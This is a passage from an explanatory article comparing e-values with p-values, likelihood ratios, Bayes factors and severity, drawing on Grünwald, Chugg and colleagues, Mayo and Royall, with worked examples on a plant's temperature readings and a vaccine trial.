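The e-value also handles the search through 20 subgroups. Suppose the analysts specify an effect of 1.96 standard errors in advance, and the data show exactly that difference in subgroup 13 and none elsewhere. A bet on subgroup 13 alone gives an e-value of 6.8, while equal bets on all 20 subgroups give an average of 0.48. An average of e-values is always an e-value, even when the results depend on one another in unknown ways.

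This builds a correction for searching into the measure, but it shares a drawback with severity, since identical data can give different results. The team that drew the number 13 from a hat would have an e-value of 6.8, while a team that bet on every subgroup would have 0.48. The correction also relies on honesty, because an analyst can look at the results first and then claim to have bet on subgroup 13 all along. Grünwald warns that "e-hacking", though harder than p-hacking, is still possible.

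### Many e-values for one null hypothesis

Even honest analysts can bet differently on the same data. If the readings average 152 degrees, a bet on a mean of 153 against 150 gives an e-value of 4.5, while a bet on 152 against 150 gives 7.4. An ordinary significance test can also be treated as a bet that pays 20 if the p-value is 0.05 or less and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff is 1 if the mean is 150, so the payoff is a valid e-value, and for these readings it is 20.

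The all-or-nothing bet shows why a small e-value need not support the null hypothesis. An average of 151.6 narrowly misses the 5% threshold and makes this e-value zero, although the readings slightly favour 153 over 150. A bettor who stakes nothing keeps exactly one dollar, however false the null is. Chugg and colleagues accept a small e-value as support for the null only if its reciprocal is an e-value against the rival and the rival is a serious hypothesis about the world.

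A large e-value need not support a rival hypothesis either. In 2005 Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev showed that file-compression software could substantially shorten strings of bits from standard random-number generators. If the bits were independent flips of a fair coin, such savings would be very improbable. Each bit saved doubles an e-value against that hypothesis, so saving 20 bits gives an e-value of about a million. This e-value is still at most a likelihood ratio, but the rival in that ratio is a complicated probability distribution implied by the compression program, and nobody thinks it generated the data. An e-value can therefore count against a hypothesis even when there is no credible alternative. Mayo regards being able to do this as an advantage of significance tests.

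Most researchers in the field choose the bet that maximizes the average logarithm of the bettor's money if the rival hypothesis is true. For two simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is the only bet that does this. This criterion rules out the all-or-nothing bet, because a bettor who loses it has nothing left to stake on the next study. But Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians agree less about this criterion than error statisticians do about power.

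### What the guarantee costs

E-values usually need more extreme data than p-values. At the plant, an average of 151.64 is enough for a one-sided p-value of 0.05, but a likelihood ratio of 20 requires an average of at least 152.45, even with the most favourable rival named in advance. If the mean is 150, only 0.7% of samples of 100 readings have an average that high, far below the guaranteed limit of 5%. The stricter threshold also misses more real problems. If the mean is 153, the significance test detects the problem 91% of the time and the e-value 71% of the time.

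In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2022) works out the corresponding confidence interval for normal data. At its narrowest, the e-value interval extends 2.72 standard errors on each side of the average, compared with the usual 1.96. For an average of 152, it runs from 149.3 to 154.7 and so includes 150, which the usual interval just excludes. Grünwald considers the extra width worthwhile because the interval remains valid when nobody knows how the sample size was chosen.

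Researchers can convert a p-value they have already calculated into an e-value, but only a very small p-value gives a large e-value. The reciprocal of a p-value doesn't work, because its average under the null hypothesis is infinite. One valid conversion is 1/(2√p), which requires a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. Grünwald also notes that statisticians have not yet developed e-values for a great many problems where they have p-values.

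In return, researchers can add to their evidence. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1, which is promising enough that the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. The usual ways of combining p-values fail because the second group would not have existed if the first had looked hopeless. The researchers can instead multiply e-values, so an e-value of 4 from the first group and 6 from the second give a combined e-value of 24.

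Multiplying e-values is safe only if each new one has an average of at most 1 under the null, given everything already observed. New independent patients satisfy this if the researchers choose the bet before seeing their results. Two engineers who each calculate 4.5 from the same 100 readings cannot multiply their results to get an e-value of 20, because the product would average about 8,100 instead of 1 if the mean were 150. They can average their e-values, but the result is still 4.5.

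Early stopping requires an e-process, and a series of e-values is not always one. Suppose a crew uses a two-sided test and calculates the all-or-nothing e-value afresh at each of ten looks. Each e-value is valid by itself, but the chance that at least one reaches 20 is 19%, the same as for repeated significance tests. The crew needs a single bet that carries its winnings and losses from one look to the next.

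### Levels chosen after seeing the data

E-values also let researchers choose the significance level after seeing the data, which Neyman and Pearson's tests forbid. Suppose health officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if a trial shows at the 5% level that a vaccine is more than 30% effective. The p-value turns out to be 0.001, and the virus is spreading faster than expected, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40, or the whole population. Neyman and Pearson's rules don't let them treat the result as if they had planned a test at the 0.1% level.

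Grünwald shows why this is unsafe. Suppose that if the null hypothesis is true, vaccinating the over-60s causes a loss of 20 units, vaccinating the over-40s a loss of 100, and vaccinating everyone a loss of 500. The officials want the average loss under the null to be at most 1. They choose the most drastic action whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is no more than 1. They therefore vaccinate the over-60s if the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, the over-40s if it is between 0.002 and 0.01, and everyone if it is lower still. The average loss under the null is then

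$$0.04 \times 20 + 0.008 \times 100 + 0.002 \times 500 = 2.6,$$

which is well over the limit. With more grades of action, it can grow indefinitely.

With an e-value, the officials take the most drastic action whose loss doesn't exceed it. With an e-value of 120, they could vaccinate the over-40s but not everyone. The loss is never greater than the e-value, and the e-value averages at most 1 under the null, so the average loss under the null is also at most 1. This argument holds even if the results influenced which actions the officials considered, in ways nobody can reconstruct. Grünwald also proves that every admissible rule with this protection is based on some e-value.

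The officials still have to fix the bet before the trial, and their limit on the average loss can't depend on the trial's results. The limit also covers only the average over repeated trials, so an unlucky trial can still lead to a very large loss. For an error statistician, this does extend long-run performance, but it doesn't show how well the trial tested any particular claim about the vaccine.

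### Twenty-one criteria

Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with the older measures on their 21 criteria, including two versions of the likelihood principle. The table gives their verdicts on nine of the criteria. Its Bayes factors use priors that don't depend on the sampling plan, and its last column covers cases where at least one e-value or e-process meets the criterion.

| Criterion | P-values | Simple likelihood ratios | Subjective Bayes factors | All e-values | Some e-values |
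|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits false alarms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can assess one hypothesis alone | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Means the same at any sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the truth as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
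| Loose likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows early stopping within a study | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows a new study because the last looked promising | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Among measures that can handle composite hypotheses, e-values meet the most criteria, even counting only the criteria that every e-value meets. Chugg and colleagues warn against reading the list as a scorecard, since the criteria are not equally important. Another reason for caution is that Ramdas and Grünwald helped develop e-values, and some of the criteria, such as allowing a new study after a promising one, come from the literature that promotes e-values.

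The strict likelihood principle is the one discussed so far. The bet on a 0.75 chance of heads satisfies it because it pays 4.8 dollars for nine heads and three tails under either sampling plan. The all-or-nothing bet violates it. The same tosses are significant at the 5% level only under the three-tails plan, so the bet pays 20 dollars under that plan and nothing under the other.

Even the best e-processes only partly meet the strict principle when the hypotheses are composite. Statisticians define an e-process for a sequence of observations specified in advance. In Pratt's story, the broken voltmeter changed what the engineer could have observed, and it isn't yet clear how to define a general e-process that ignores such changes.

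The loose principle requires only that the evidence never exceed some likelihood ratio with a member of the null hypothesis in the denominator. Every e-value satisfies this, because anyone can construct the rival hypothesis from the e-value afterwards. If p is the null distribution, the distribution q that is proportional to p(x)E(x) always satisfies E ≤ q/p. For the all-or-nothing bet on the coin, q describes a fair coin that produces only significant results. Nobody believes in such a coin, so a likelihoodist has little reason to be pleased that a significance test can satisfy this version of the likelihood principle.

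A low false-alarm rate is also easy to achieve. A bettor who never stakes anything will never raise a false alarm, but will never discover anything either. A low rate is therefore not enough for Mayo, who also requires a test to be capable of finding the error.

### Severity from e-values

We cannot tell from a single e-value of 6.7 against "150 or below" whether the readings are good evidence for a mean above 151 or above 153. Grünwald suggests that Mayo could base severity on e-values instead of p-values, which would mean calculating an e-value for each claim. The table does this for an average of 152. Each bet follows Grünwald's recipe and compares the limit in the claim with a rival 2.45 degrees higher, the best choice for reaching an e-value of 20 with 100 readings.

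| Claim about the true mean | Severity | E-value against the claim's denial |
|---|---|---|
| above 149 | 0.999 | 77 |
| above 150 | 0.98 | 6.7 |
| above 151 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| above 152 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| above 153 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

Both columns rank the claims in the same order, and neither supports an emergency. But the e-values are more conservative, and only the claim "above 149" has one over 20. They are also harder to interpret at the lower end. The 0.58 arises because the bettor chose a rival of 153.45, which fits the readings worse than 151 does. A bet on 152 would have made money, so the 0.58 doesn't mean that the water is probably at 151 or below.

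These e-values are attractive mainly because they don't change with the stopping rule. The crew that planned 100 readings and the crew that tested after every ten both have an e-value of 6.7 against "150 or below", while the severity of "above 150" is 0.98 for the first and about 0.90 for the second. Royall would welcome this agreement, and an error statistician gets a valid limit on the error rate, because if the null is true, the chance of ever reaching 6.7 is at most 15%, however often a crew tests.

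That limit covers both crews because it allows for the worst stopping rule, but it doesn't make their actual error rates equal. If the mean is 150, a crew that looks only once, after 100 readings, gets an e-value this high in 2.3% of samples. Mayo could accept the 15% as a safe bound when nobody knows why a crew stopped. But when the plan is known, using the bound discards information about how severe the test was.

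### Replies from likelihoodists and Bayesians

A likelihoodist has the opposite complaint, that the error guarantee adds nothing to the evidence. For two simple hypotheses, the e-value is the likelihood ratio, which a likelihoodist would report anyway. Its average of 1 under the null depends on results that nobody observed, so on Royall's view that property matters only for planning the study. If someone chose 0.75 after the tosses, the coin's ratio of 4.8 would no longer be an e-value, but a likelihoodist would not discount it.

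Grünwald defends e-values as evidence on the grounds that they can guide decisions. He argues that evidence would have no empirical meaning if no additional information could ever turn it into reliable decisions. Reliable decisions require trustworthy prior probabilities when they are based on a likelihood ratio, and a sampling plan and significance level that researchers fixed in advance and followed when they are based on a p-value. E-values can guide decisions in a wider range of circumstances, including when the options changed after the results came in.

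This is a good reason to report e-values, but it doesn't refute Royall, who treats action as a separate question. A measure can be safer to act on without being a better description of the evidence. Grünwald accepts that evidence need not always be used to make a decision.

Bayesians have responded by claiming that their approach also provides the guarantee. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, point out that a likelihood ratio is an e-value only relative to a distribution under which its average is 1. The ratio for 153 over 150 averages 1 if the mean is 150, and its reciprocal averages 1 if the mean is 153. So if the mean is 153, the readings will favour 150 by a factor of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. The same inequality therefore limits how often the evidence misleads against either hypothesis, although the second guarantee requires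 someone to specify the rival to 150.

This second guarantee limits how often the readings will strongly favour 150 when the mean is 153, but it doesn't ensure that they will strongly favour 153. With 100 readings, the ratio for 153 stays below 20 in 31% of samples.

For a Bayesian, the guarantee also doesn't determine how large the ratio must be before the engineers act. Polson and colleagues derive that threshold from the prior odds and how bad each mistake would be. If 150 and 153 are equally probable beforehand, and a false alarm is as bad as a missed emergency, any ratio above 1 justifies raising the alarm. The observed ratio of 4.5 is well above that threshold, though far below the 20 needed for a 5% guarantee.

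Grünwald, De Heide and Koolen hope that followers of Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys will accept e-values. That is plausible for the t-test, where one calculation is both a Bayes factor with a standard prior and a test with a known limit on false alarms. They don't list Royall or Mayo, who can use the same e-value and still disagree about whether the crew that kept testing has weaker evidence.
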